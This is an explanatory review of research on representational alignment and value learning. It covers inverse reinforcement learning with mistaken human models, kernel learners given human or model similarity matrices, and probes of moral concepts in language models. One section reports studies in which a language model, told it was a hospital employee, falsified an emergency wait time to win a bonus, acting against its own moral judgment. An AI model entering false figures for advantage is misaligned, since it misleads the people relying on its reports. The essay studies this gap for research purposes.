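The discount γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward or penalty. The last term is the mismatch between the real task *T* and the person's picture of it. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it adds up the absolute differences between the true probability of each outcome and the probability the person assumes, and takes the largest total. If a door opens one time in ten and the person believes it never opens, the mismatch is 0.1 for the door opening plus 0.1 for it staying shut, or 0.2.

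With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.2, the limit is

$$\frac{0.9\times1}{(1-0.9)^2}\times0.2=18$$

This bound excludes very little. Rewards between −1 and 1, discounted at 0.9, add up to between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20. If a building is always open but Alice believes it is always locked, the mismatch is 2 and the bound is 180, which excludes nothing. The bound is more informative for short-sighted tasks: with a discount of 0.5 and the original mismatch, it is 0.4, while the largest possible gap is 4.

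*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives the bound and shows that it is tight, meaning that no smaller limit of this form holds for every task. The bound describes the worst case, so it allows for large errors but doesn't show that they occur in ordinary tasks. The paper also studies a somewhat different problem, in which the expert and the learner act in different environments, such as two cars that handle differently. Alice, by contrast, walks through the same streets as everyone else but is mistaken about them.

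Research on observers whose assumptions about behavior are slightly wrong gives better support for the worry. Skalse and Abate characterize which errors an observer can tolerate, and conclude that very mild errors in its assumptions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that nearly all models of behavior are sensitive to a wrong assumption about how actions lead to outcomes, which is the mistake a standard observer makes about Alice. But these results also count against the proposed solution, because any model of human construals will be somewhat wrong too, and an observer that relies on it may misjudge people in new ways.

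### The simulation and the human study

To check that the problem arises in practice, Rane and colleagues turned Alice's city into a grid maze. Dark blue squares are locked buildings, light blue "notches" are unlocked ones, and a pink and a yellow square are the two destinations. The team simulated four people, one for each combination of preferred color and understanding of notches, and had each walk through three mazes.

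The difficult case is the simulated person who prefers pink but ignores the notches, who can reach pink in only one of the three mazes and goes to yellow in the other two. The standard method confidently but wrongly inferred that yellow had the higher reward, while the joint method correctly inferred that pink did. The two methods did about equally well when the simulated person understood notches, so considering construals did little harm when it wasn't needed.

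Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker realized they could pass through notches and whether the walker preferred pink.

| Walker | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

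Even in the difficult case, 70 of the 100 people got the right answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Across the four cases, people's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint method and at 0.76 with those of the standard one. Each correlation is based on only four points, so the difference between them is weak evidence by itself. The difficult case is clearer evidence, because most participants chose the same answer as the joint method.

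The instructions also made the task easier by telling participants that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that everyone picks their preferred color if they think they can reach it. The study therefore shows that people can take another person's construal into account when someone suggests it, but not how often they do so unprompted. The joint method had similar help, because Rane and colleagues built in the one feature people might overlook. They acknowledge that real settings have countless such features and that a simple hard-coded model would not be enough.

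### Knowing a person's concepts without sharing them

In these experiments, the successful observer has both an accurate map of the maze and a model of Alice's inaccurate one. If it had only her map, it would not know that the building was unlocked and couldn't tell her about the shortcut. So the experiments support the conclusion that a machine needs to *know* how people represent a situation, which is a narrower claim than the title of the 2023 paper makes. An RSA score instead measures whether the machine's own representations resemble people's.

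Rane and colleagues could reply that some conceptual differences are too deep for this. Their 2024 paper describes an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both talk about "motion" but can't have a productive discussion, since one theory is about changes of quality and the other about the mechanics of projectiles. Historians of science do learn what Aristotelians meant by motion without giving up modern physics, but it takes them a lot of study. That difficulty may be the better argument for sharing concepts, because an observer whose representations already resemble a person's can use its own as a first guess instead of building a model of the person from nothing.

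Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Dimensions of Disagreement* that people do this with each other, but expect it to be much harder between people and artificial systems in unfamiliar domains such as protein folding.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Oktar and colleagues also explain why it matters where a disagreement comes from. They distinguish divergence, a difference in judgment, from misalignment, a difference in how two parties represent the matter. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII diverged over whether the sun is at the center of the universe. One can measure this as the difference between the probabilities they would have given the claim *S*:

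$$\left|P_G(S)-P_U(S)\right|$$

Misalignment can exist even when this difference is almost zero. Early sun-centered and earth-centered models predicted similar positions for the planets in the sky, even though their supporters pictured very different universes.

More evidence may not help in such a case. Astronomers on both sides knew that the stars look the same size all year. Those who put the earth at the center took this as confirmation of their view, because the stars would then always be equally far away. Their opponents also took it as confirmation of their own view, because they thought the stars were so distant that the earth's movement made no visible difference.

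The right fix for a model's wrong value judgment may therefore depend on how the model represents the action. Suppose a model rates refusing to pay a taxi driver as acceptable. If it represents the refusal as a kind of theft but also rates theft as acceptable, more examples of what people condemn might correct it. If it instead groups the refusal with ordinary payments, as in the four-action example, those examples may change how it rates theft without changing how it rates the refusal.

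Oktar and colleagues apply the distinction between divergence and misalignment to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. RLHF reduces divergence but does not necessarily reduce misalignment. It could make misalignment harder to detect, because a model that has learned never to disagree with people gives fewer signs that it represents things differently. A single answer can reveal divergence, but detecting misalignment takes a pattern of answers across many items or access to the model's internals.

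People are often misaligned with each other too. Oktar and colleagues cite work by Marti and others, who used words for animals and politicians to estimate that there are 10 to 30 variants of common concepts in the population. People mistakenly assumed that others shared their variant. If people can mostly understand each other despite that much variation, concept alignment can't require a perfect match.

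### Understanding values without acting on them

A machine that represents values exactly as people do might still not act on them, just as a con artist may understand very well what a victim cares about and still cheat them.

Language models show a similar gap. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave open models scenarios in which doing the wrong thing has some advantage. In one, a hospital employee has to record the average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including the employee's own. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct picked the honest figure when asked which option the employee should choose, but when told that it *was* the employee, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

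Overall, this model took the action it had judged wrong in one in five of the screened scenarios. It could reason before judging but had to act by giving only a letter, and letting it think about the stakes first reduced the gap between its judgments and actions. But the lack of a chance to reason can't fully explain the gap, since the model acted against its judgment less often in matched scenarios without the pressure.

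The most relevant comparison is between two models trained from the same Llama-3.1 weights. Meta's version had the gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from those weights by its own method. So what a model learns about morality in its initial training does not determine whether the model acts on it. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier work suggests a possible reason. In the models studied, initial training produced a broad representation of morality, but when later training taught them to refuse requests, their refusals used only a narrow part of it, concerned with harm.

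These were small models, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap "widens sharply" when models operate as autonomous agents. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested ten frontier models and 55 people on everyday dilemmas drawn from Reddit. The values that models reported on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.3 with those they acted on, compared with 0.4 for people. Making models more like people would probably not close the gap, since people have one too.

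None of these studies compared the models' representations with people's, so they don't directly test whether representational alignment is sufficient. They do show that a model can reach the right moral judgment and still act against it, which a similarity score would not reveal. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) favor combining tests of behavior with inspection of a model's internals, but they also caution that internal measures may concern concepts that have little to do with how well a model does a task.

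### Is it a prerequisite?

Researchers disagree about whether representational alignment is necessary for value alignment, though hardly anyone claims it is sufficient. Rane and colleagues call concept alignment a prerequisite in the title of their 2023 paper, but conclude only that value alignment "may often be impossible" without it. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes the strong claim without qualification: "Value alignment stands upon state-representation alignment."

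This conflicts with the survey by Sucholutsky and colleagues, which describes representational alignment as "not a prerequisite for aligned outputs" and no guarantee of them either. Rane, Sucholutsky and Griffiths co-wrote both the survey and the 2023 paper, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. Part of the difference is that the survey is about outputs, while the 2023 paper is about how a machine could work out what people value in the first place.

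The survey is right as a matter of logic. The two sorting algorithms get the same result in different ways, and a machine could likewise treat people well in every situation while representing those situations very differently from how people do. There is also some evidence against a simple practical version of the claim. The survey reports a finding by Sucholutsky and Griffiths that models learned a new task well from a few examples when their representations were either very close to people's or very far from them. Models in between needed more data.

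Nobody tests a machine in every situation, and Reis and La Cava note that a model may behave well on the inputs used for training and testing and badly on others. If its concepts differ from people's, good behavior on the tested cases is less reason to expect good behavior elsewhere. Defenders of the strong claim can point to this as a good reason to care about representations, but it shows only that aligning them helps with generalizing, not that alignment is necessary.

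*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* offers a different defense. It accepts that methods such as RLHF work, but only where people and the model already share representations "tacitly". This could be true, but unless someone measures the sharing separately, every success can be attributed to shared representations and every failure to their absence, so no result could refute the claim.

The first version of *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) called representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment. The current version makes the weaker claim that it is "helpful (although not sufficient)". The paper's experiments on learning human judgments could not support a stronger claim than that.

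The weaker claim has a plausible mechanism. According to the survey, a system's initial representations constrain what it will learn to output. Suppose a person tells a machine that stealing a quarter is wrong. If the machine represents refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar to stealing, as people do, it can infer that refusing is probably wrong too. If it represents the refusal as similar to paying for coffee, it needs a separate correction and may leave a driver unpaid before it gets one. Either machine could end up with the right values, but the first would need less feedback and do less harm while learning.

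## Do models with more human-like representations learn human values faster and more safely?

In the 2024 NeurIPS conference version of their paper, Wynn and colleagues tested whether a machine with more human-like representations needs less feedback and does less harm while learning values. Learners with more human-like representations chose better among actions they had never tried. The evidence that they did less harm while learning is weaker, and the study measured speed directly only in simulations.

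### A learner that has only similarities to go on

Wynn and colleagues imagine a robot assistant that learns from its owner's feedback. The robot should avoid harm while it is still learning, which is called safe exploration. It also has to learn quickly, because few owners would give it thousands of rounds of feedback.

To isolate the effect of representations, the team fixed them in advance and let each learner work out only how to get from them to value scores. Kernel methods make this possible, because their predictions depend on the items only through their similarities. The predicted score for a new action *x* is

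$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the actions the learner already knows about, *k* is the kernel, and the α<sub>i</sub> are weights that the learner fits to the feedback. A researcher can therefore give the learner a similarity matrix from any source, such as a language model or a group of people. The matrix serves as the learner's whole representation of the actions, and no amount of feedback changes it.

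### Two known actions and one new one

The theory uses Gaussian process regression, a kernel method that treats the similarity of two actions as the covariance of their scores, or how strongly the scores tend to rise and fall together. Its best guess for a new action is

$$\hat y=k_*^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y$$

Here *y* holds the scores of the known actions, *K* their similarities to each other, and *k*<sub>*</sub> the new action's similarities to them. Suppose the learner knows the scores *y*<sub>0</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> of two actions. Let σ² be the variance of each, *c<sub>p</sub>* their similarity to each other, and *c<sub>g</sub>* the new action's similarity to either one. Writing out the inverse gives

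$$\hat y=\frac{c_g(\sigma^2-c_p)(y_0+y_1)}{(\sigma^2-c_p)(\sigma^2+c_p)}=\frac{c_g(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2+c_p}$$

In an invented example, a score of 0 is neutral. The owner gives stealing a quarter −40 and refusing to pay a taxi −30, for a total of −70. The new action is demanding that the taxi driver buy you dinner. The variance is 1. The example compares a teacher, who has the same similarities as the owner, with two students who each get one similarity wrong by 0.3.

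| Learner | *c<sub>p</sub>* (known to known) | *c<sub>g</sub>* (new to known) | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.6 | −28 | 0 |
| Student who underrates *c<sub>g</sub>* | 0.5 | 0.3 | −14 | 14 |
| Student who underrates *c<sub>p</sub>* | 0.2 | 0.6 | −35 | 7 |

The same mistake about similarity harms the prediction twice as much when it involves the new action. The new action's similarity to the known ones, *c<sub>g</sub>*, determines how much of what the learner knows carries over. If it is zero, the prediction is zero too, and the learner can infer nothing about the dinner from two penalties for cheating people. The similarity between the two known actions, *c<sub>p</sub>*, only corrects for double counting. If they are nearly identical, the second penalty adds little information, so the learner should give the pair less weight.

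Wynn and colleagues extend this to any number of known actions, but the formula they print does not give the two-action result when there are two. With *n* known actions, a variance of 1 and equal similarities, the algebra comes to

$$\hat y=\frac{c_g\sum_i y_i}{1+(n-1)c_p}$$

Here a small error in *c<sub>g</sub>* matters more than an equal error in *c<sub>p</sub>* only if *c<sub>g</sub>* exceeds *c<sub>p</sub>* by less than 1/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.04 for 25 known actions. This should usually hold when an experimenter splits the actions at random, because the new actions are then about as similar to the known ones as the known ones are to each other.

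### What the theory leaves open

In the theory, any departure from the teacher's prediction is an error, but that prediction may differ from what the owner thinks. If the owner would give the taxi dinner −35, the student who underrates *c<sub>p</sub>* is exactly right, while the learner with perfectly human similarities is off by 7.

More general work on kernels supports the same point. According to *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), a kernel learner needs fewer examples when more of the target function lies along the kernel's leading directions. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) traces the idea that a kernel should fit the learning target back to Cristianini and others in 2001. So human judgments of how similar actions are should help a machine learn a value only to the extent that they match how people rate those actions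 on that value.

The alignment measure also doesn't fully match the theory. Wynn and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the similarities, but the learner uses their actual values. Suppose a third student squares both of the teacher's similarities, giving a *c<sub>p</sub>* of 0.25 and a *c<sub>g</sub>* of 0.36. The order is unchanged, so the alignment score is a perfect 1, yet the student predicts about −20 and is off by 8.

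### The simulations

Before using human data, the team ran more than 2,300 simulated experiments with three kinds of kernel learner. Each action had a morality score between −3 and 3. At each step the learner saw ten randomly chosen actions, picked one, and received a reward close to that action's score. A run ended when the learner had picked the best available action five times in a row.

The most aligned learners got a similarity matrix computed from the morality scores. In the paper's first version, Wynn and colleagues give the formula as 6 − |*m<sub>i</sub>* − *m<sub>j</sub>*|, where *m<sub>i</sub>* and *m<sub>j</sub>* are the two actions' scores. To reduce alignment, they replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones before computing the matrix.

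Depending on the kind of learner, alignment correlated positively with average reward (0.65 to 0.75) and negatively with the number of immoral actions (−0.70 to −0.80) and the number of steps needed (−0.61 to −0.74). Below a certain level of alignment, the learners did worse than Thompson sampling, a standard method that ignored similarities between actions and learned about each one separately.

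These results confirm that the mechanism works, but under very favorable conditions. The perfectly aligned learner's matrix contains the distance between every pair of morality scores. Once the learner knows the scores of two actions with different scores, it has enough information to work out all the others. Real similarity judgments mix morality with everything else that makes two actions alike, so they are a harder test.

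### Fifty actions and 400 people

For the human study, Wynn and colleagues took 50 situations from the Justice category of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, and rewrote them as actions. The actions include stealing a quarter from a storekeeper, asking a police officer for directions, and demanding an Oscar because you have already won a Golden Globe.

The team recruited 400 English-speaking internet users in the United States. Half rated how similar two actions were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 50 actions made 1,225 pairs, and each person rated 140 of them, so every pair got more than 20 ratings. The other half rated the actions on ten values, with 20 people assigned to each value. Some of these values are clearly moral, such as fairness, honesty and compassion, while others, such as popularity and difficulty, are not.

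The machine similarities came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers, and four were GPT models, which the team asked to rate how related two actions were. Alignment with the human matrix ranged from 0.063, for Doc2Vec and one of the sentence-embedding models, to 0.396, for GPT-4.

Even GPT-4 was therefore far from human-like. The theory treats similarities as random numbers with the same mean and spread σ in both systems, which makes the typical gap between a model's similarity and the human one

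$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between them. At 0.063 this is 1.37σ and at 0.396 it is 1.10σ, so the best model's typical gap would be only about a fifth smaller than the worst model's. The study compares poor matches with somewhat better ones.

A kernel learner then used each model's matrix to train on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps. At each step it chose from ten of them and received a reward close to the chosen action's average human rating. Any action rated below 50 counted as bad. Afterwards the learner chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. The team repeated this 100 times per model.

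### Better choices among unseen actions

The table gives the correlations between a model's alignment and its learner's performance. If alignment helps, the reward columns should be positive and the bad-action columns negative.

| Value | Reward, while learning | Bad actions, while learning | Reward, unseen actions | Bad actions, unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.360 | 0.139 | 0.631 | −0.691 |
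| Integrity | 0.230 | 0.218 | 0.610 | −0.506 |
| Loyalty | 0.350 | 0.095 | 0.598 | −0.561 |
| Social status | 0.131 | −0.188 | 0.550 | −0.662 |
| Compassion | 0.326 | 0.132 | 0.533 | −0.564 |
| Popularity | 0.235 | −0.204 | 0.453 | −0.577 |
| Honesty | 0.075 | −0.122 | 0.405 | −0.293 |
| Fairness | 0.150 | −0.180 | 0.353 | −0.340 |
| Enjoyability | 0.311 | −0.151 | 0.225 | −0.222 |
| Difficulty | 0.130 | −0.174 | −0.241 | 0.222 |

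On unseen actions, the results match the prediction for nine of the ten values, with the strongest effect for morality. These nine results are not independent, because the tests for all ten values use the same 50 actions, models and human similarity matrix, and people who rate an action as moral will often rate it as honest and fair too.

The results also supported the theory's more specific prediction. When Wynn and colleagues measured alignment only on pairs of one known and one unseen action, its correlation with reward on unseen actions rose to 0.770 for morality, compared with 0.497 when they used only pairs of known actions. Mixed pairs also gave the higher correlation for every other value except difficulty. Part of the gap may come from measurement noise, however, since a 25–25 split of known and unseen actions gives 625 mixed pairs but only 300 pairs of known actions.

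For difficulty, the relationship was reversed, and better-aligned learners chose worse among unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty doesn't reflect a shared value because it depends too much on each person's abilities. Another possible explanation is that people weren't thinking about effort when they judged similarity. For example, opening a café and paying for a coffee at one, both on the list, seem related, but opening a café is much harder. If so, human similarity judgments don't fit the human difficulty ratings, and alignment should help little, according to the kernel theory.

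### Are human similarities special?

The 20 models differ in many ways besides alignment. GPT-4 is better at language than Doc2Vec, so its similarities might be more useful for learning almost anything about a text. Wynn and colleagues therefore changed alignment directly, by gradually blending each model's matrix with the human one. Performance improved for every model on every measure. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations, though it doesn't show that the added information has to be human. Blending in the matrix of a much better language model might also have helped.

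The control used a similarity matrix based on the number of characters in each description, and a corresponding task in which longer descriptions earned more reward. Counts of bad actions are out of 1,000 steps.

| Similarity matrix | What earns reward | Average reward, while learning | Bad actions, while learning | Average reward, unseen actions | Bad actions, unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
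| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

During learning, each matrix was better at its own task, so human similarities don't make a learner better at everything. On unseen actions, the length matrix failed even at predicting length, where it should have been ideal, and did slightly worse than the human one. Wynn and colleagues explain that its results depended heavily on how the actions were split into halves, and that in further runs it usually matched or beat the human matrix. Length is also a weak baseline for learning morality, because it doesn't reflect what the words mean.

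In the control runs, learners given a matrix of fully human similarities did well on morality and even better on fairness, where they made about 3 bad choices per 1,000 on unseen actions. For compassion, the same matrix led to 410 bad choices per 1,000. That is fewer than the 562 with the length matrix, but few people would want an assistant that makes callous choices about 40% of the time.

### Was the learning itself safer?

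The learning-phase results, which matter most for safe exploration, are mixed. Better-aligned learners earned more reward on all ten values but took slightly more bad actions on morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty. For morality, the correlation between alignment and bad actions was +0.139.

Wynn and colleagues looked into this and found that the better-aligned learners took more actions rated just below the cutoff of 50 and far fewer rated near 0. A count of bad actions treats the two alike. A learner that takes 40 actions rated 48 has twice as many bad actions as one that takes 20 rated 5, but has probably done much less harm. The explanation is plausible and fits the higher average rewards. It also means the count is a poor measure of safety, even when it favors alignment. Adding up how far each bad action falls below 50 would be a better measure.

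The length of the learning phase may be another reason for the weak correlations. Over 1,000 steps, a learner tries each of the 25 actions 40 times on average, so it can find good actions by trial and error even if its similarities are poor. The human study also gives little evidence about learning speed, because every learner ran for the same number of steps and the team dropped the measure of how many steps a learner needs. A higher average reward over the 1,000 steps could reflect faster learning or better choices at the end.

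Moreover, nothing in these learners was designed to avoid harm. They chose by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward for each available action from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with very uncertain consequences can easily win. Engineers who tune physical machines often can't afford that. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, describe a family of algorithms that try an option only if

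$$\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x)\ge h$$

where μ is the predicted value, σ the uncertainty of the prediction, β the degree of caution and *h* the lowest acceptable value.

The kernel determines both μ and σ, so a learner with misaligned similarities may be wrong about how much it knows. In the two-action example, the variance that remains for the new action is

$$1-\frac{2c_g^2}{1+c_p}$$

This is 0.52 with the teacher's similarities. It falls to 0.15 if a student believes that the new action is 0.8 similar to the known ones instead of 0.6. If both known actions were harmless, this student would be confident that the new one is harmless too, and would try it too early. Overrating similarity is therefore more dangerous here than underrating it, but a correlation over all pairs does not distinguish the two.

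Fiedler and colleagues found that such guarantees are fragile even in engineering. They depend on a limit on how complicated the true function is, as measured by the kernel. Engineers have no established method for deriving this limit from what they know about a machine, and when the limit was wrong, the simulated learners significantly violated the safety threshold. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer study behind that paper, adds that a kernel of the right type can still have the wrong settings. Better-aligned similarities might make a moral learner's uncertainty more accurate, but Wynn and colleagues did not test that.

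### How many data points are there?

Wynn and colleagues report that nearly all of their correlations are significant at *p* < 0.0001, including the 0.131 between alignment and reward while learning about social status. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.131 would have a *p*-value of about 0.58, and it would need almost 900 data points to get below 0.0001. The tests therefore seem to pool the repeated runs, of which there were 2,000 for each value. Alignment on known–unseen pairs also supports this inference, because it depends on how each run splits the actions and so must vary between runs.

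Pooling matters because a hundred runs with the same model provide plenty of evidence about that model but very little about whether alignment helps models in general. The sample for that question is at most 20 models, and effectively fewer because 13 of them come from one family.

With 20 independent models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.45 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the correlations between model averages were the same as those in the table, they would be significant for six values, including morality, on unseen actions, and for none on either measure during learning. The actual correlations between model averages may well be stronger, because averaging reduces noise. So the main result probably holds, but the small correlations from the learning phase are weak evidence either way.

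The paper is also inconsistent about difficulty. It reports no significant effect on unseen actions, which would be correct for a correlation of −0.241 across 20 models, but the same correlation would be highly significant across 2,000 runs.

### Language models acting directly

A kernel learner takes only similarities from a language model. In a further experiment, nine chat models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, played the game themselves. At each step, the model saw the previous actions and their rewards, followed by ten numbered options, and replied with a number.

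Here alignment correlated at only 0.1 with reward and −0.16 with immoral actions. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral action, and the worst averaged 2.9. Wynn and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to a ceiling effect, since developers had already trained the models extensively on human preferences and most had little room to do better. An attempt to test 28 other models, which were not trained as chatbots, failed because they did not give answers.

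The ceiling is real, but it also limits what the kernel results imply. These models had alignment scores well below 1 and still avoided stealing from storekeepers, presumably because they had learned about such actions from text and feedback. A kernel learner starts with no information about which actions are good and has to rely on similarity, so the kernel experiments probably overstate how much similarity matters to a chatbot. Wynn and colleagues suggest a harder task, which newer models would make more necessary.

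The pooling issue also affects this result. A correlation of 0.1 with the reported *p*-value of 0.013 implies roughly 600 data points, not nine. The team also asked the models to rate the actions' morality and found a correlation of −0.149 between alignment and squared error, with *p* = 0.0016. Treating the nine models' ratings of 50 actions as 450 separate observations would give that *p*-value.

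### Experiments that set the alignment themselves

No one appears to have replicated the study, but other work tests parts of the idea. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which predates the study, trained a robot arm's representation on human similarity judgments. People watched three movements and picked the two most alike. Training then pulled the representations of those two together and pushed the third away. The robot learned what a particular person wanted, such as keeping a mug away from a laptop, only after this training.

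In a fair comparison of a kind rare in this literature, rival methods got just as many human answers, but to questions about which movement people preferred. In simulation, with 1,000 answers, the similarity-trained representation led to better predictions of new preferences than any rival did. With 100 answers, it did no better on the robot arm than an untrained network.

In a study with ten real users, the similarity-trained representation captured the relevant features twice as well as a random one. It also predicted preferences better, including those of a user whose similarity judgments were not used in training, but the gain was much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues had told the users which two features were relevant, and admit that they "almost 'engineered'" the users' representations.

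*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tests the reverse case, in which a machine teaches people. The teacher and student see the same items arranged on a grid, and the teacher reveals the category of a few of them. The experimenters rearranged the teacher's grid to set alignment independently of how much the teacher knew. With 480 human students, a teacher who had 40% of the labels wrong but an alignment of 0.8 did about as well as one who made no mistakes but had an alignment of 0.3. The pattern was less clear when the categories were columns, which people didn't seem to expect. The task doesn't involve values, but it does show that changing alignment affects what people learn.

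### Does training on one value spread to similar ones?

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent extension of this work. It tests whether similarity predicts generalization in language models whose weights change during training, which Wynn and colleagues could not show with kernel learners. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave. They trained four open models toward 49 of these values, one value at a time, and used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict to measure how each training run affected all 66.

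If a model's score for following some other value rises from *a* to *a′*, the effect of the training is

$$G=\frac{a'-a}{1-a}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 0.25. If the score falls, the denominator is *a* instead.

Liu and colleagues represented each value inside a model as the average difference in activations between responses that follow the value and responses that oppose it. The similarity between two values' representations, measured before training, correlated with *G* at up to 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect another differently than the reverse. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had almost no correlation with *G* (0.05).

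The first result supports the mechanism behind Wynn and colleagues' argument, since training a model on one value does tend to spread to values it represents as similar. The second raises a doubt about their materials, because similarities between short texts may be a poor guide to how a language model will generalize from feedback. Liu and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare the descriptions. It is one of the 20 models whose similarities Wynn and colleagues gave to their learners, and most of the others were text-embedding models too.

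Liu and colleagues did not collect human similarity judgments, so their result does not show whether a model with more human-like similarities would generalize in ways that people want. Researchers could test this directly by training several models on the same few moral judgments and checking whether the models with the most human-like similarities also extend those judgments to the cases people would.

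## Do language models organize moral concepts and values as people do?

Liu and colleagues found that training a model on one value tends to affect other values it represents as similar. Training a model to be loyal might therefore also make it more obedient, or kinder, depending on which values it represents as similar to loyalty. Psychologists have studied how people's values relate to one another for decades, and several teams have recently checked whether the same relations appear in language models. Most of them compared a model with a psychological theory or with texts that people had labeled, which is less direct than comparing it with people's similarity judgments.

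### Two maps of human values

Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, usually five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which covers purity and disgust. Some versions add liberty. The theory calls care, fairness and liberty "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" because they hold groups together. A model that shared this structure would represent care as closer to fairness than to authority. A rival theory holds that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm, in which case there would be little structure to find.

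The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory covers values more broadly, including ones that aren't especially moral, such as pleasure and achievement. It places them on a circle, where neighboring values, such as achievement and power, are easy to pursue together, and opposite values, such as freedom of thought and tradition, tend to conflict. The refined version of the theory has 19 values.

The circle has firmer support than the two groups of foundations. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) describes broad cross-cultural support for the circle's structure. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Atari and others in which the two groups did not hold up consistently across cultures. A model that groups the foundations differently may therefore still resemble some people.

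### Finding a concept in a model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. They run many texts through the model, some about loyalty, say, and some neutral, and record the list of numbers *x* that each text produces at one layer. The probe learns a weight for each number, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that

$$w\cdot x+b$$

is positive for the loyalty texts and negative for the neutral ones. The model itself does not change. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, along which texts become more about loyalty. The average difference in activations between the two sets of texts, which Liu and colleagues used for values, gives a similar direction without any training.

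Once researchers have a direction for each concept, they can compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosines for all pairs of concepts form a similarity matrix.

Like a similarity score, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Steering tests this by intervening, as Lampinen and colleagues did. Researchers add a multiple of the direction *v* to the model's activations *h*,

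$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

and see whether its answers change.

### Are the moral foundations separate inside models?

Yu and colleagues studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions. They derived a direction for each of the five foundations from about 200 short scenarios, using breaches of mere convention as the contrast. To compare these directions with human judgments, they used Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. If a model's care direction matches what people mean by care, posts labeled "care" should score higher on it than posts without moral content.

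Moral posts tended to score higher than nonmoral ones for every foundation in every base model. The gap was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, measured by how far one set of scores would have to move to match the other. In the best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, a moral post outscored a nonmoral one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yu and colleagues reported each foundation at its best layer and considered only layers where moral posts scored higher, so this selection largely guaranteed a positive gap. In the smaller Llama base model, nonmoral posts scored higher in a third of the layers. Instruction tuning cut this to 4%.

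Steering gave better evidence that the directions can influence a model's answers about its moral priorities. Adding a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation on a standard moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The change was close to linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. However, a questionnaire does not show how a model would behave.

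Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several dimensions rather than just harm. But separate directions are easy to find. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six nonmoral concepts, including verb tense and grammatical number, and all six reached perfect accuracy. Scenarios about contamination and scenarios about disobedience also differ in topic, so a model could separate them without any moral concept.

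Reblitz-Richardson mainly asked how the foundations relate to each other. The study used three base models from Ai2's OLMo family, with 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters, and 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations. Each pair had one moral sentence and one neutral sentence that were otherwise similar. A Claude model wrote the pairs from handwritten examples, and automated checks filtered them.

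The directions for the six moral foundations are distinct but have something in common. In the smallest model, the average cosine between them was about 0.26. It would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and near 0 if the foundations were unrelated. Cosines between random directions in a space of this size would rarely exceed 0.07, and those between the six nonmoral concepts averaged 0.013.

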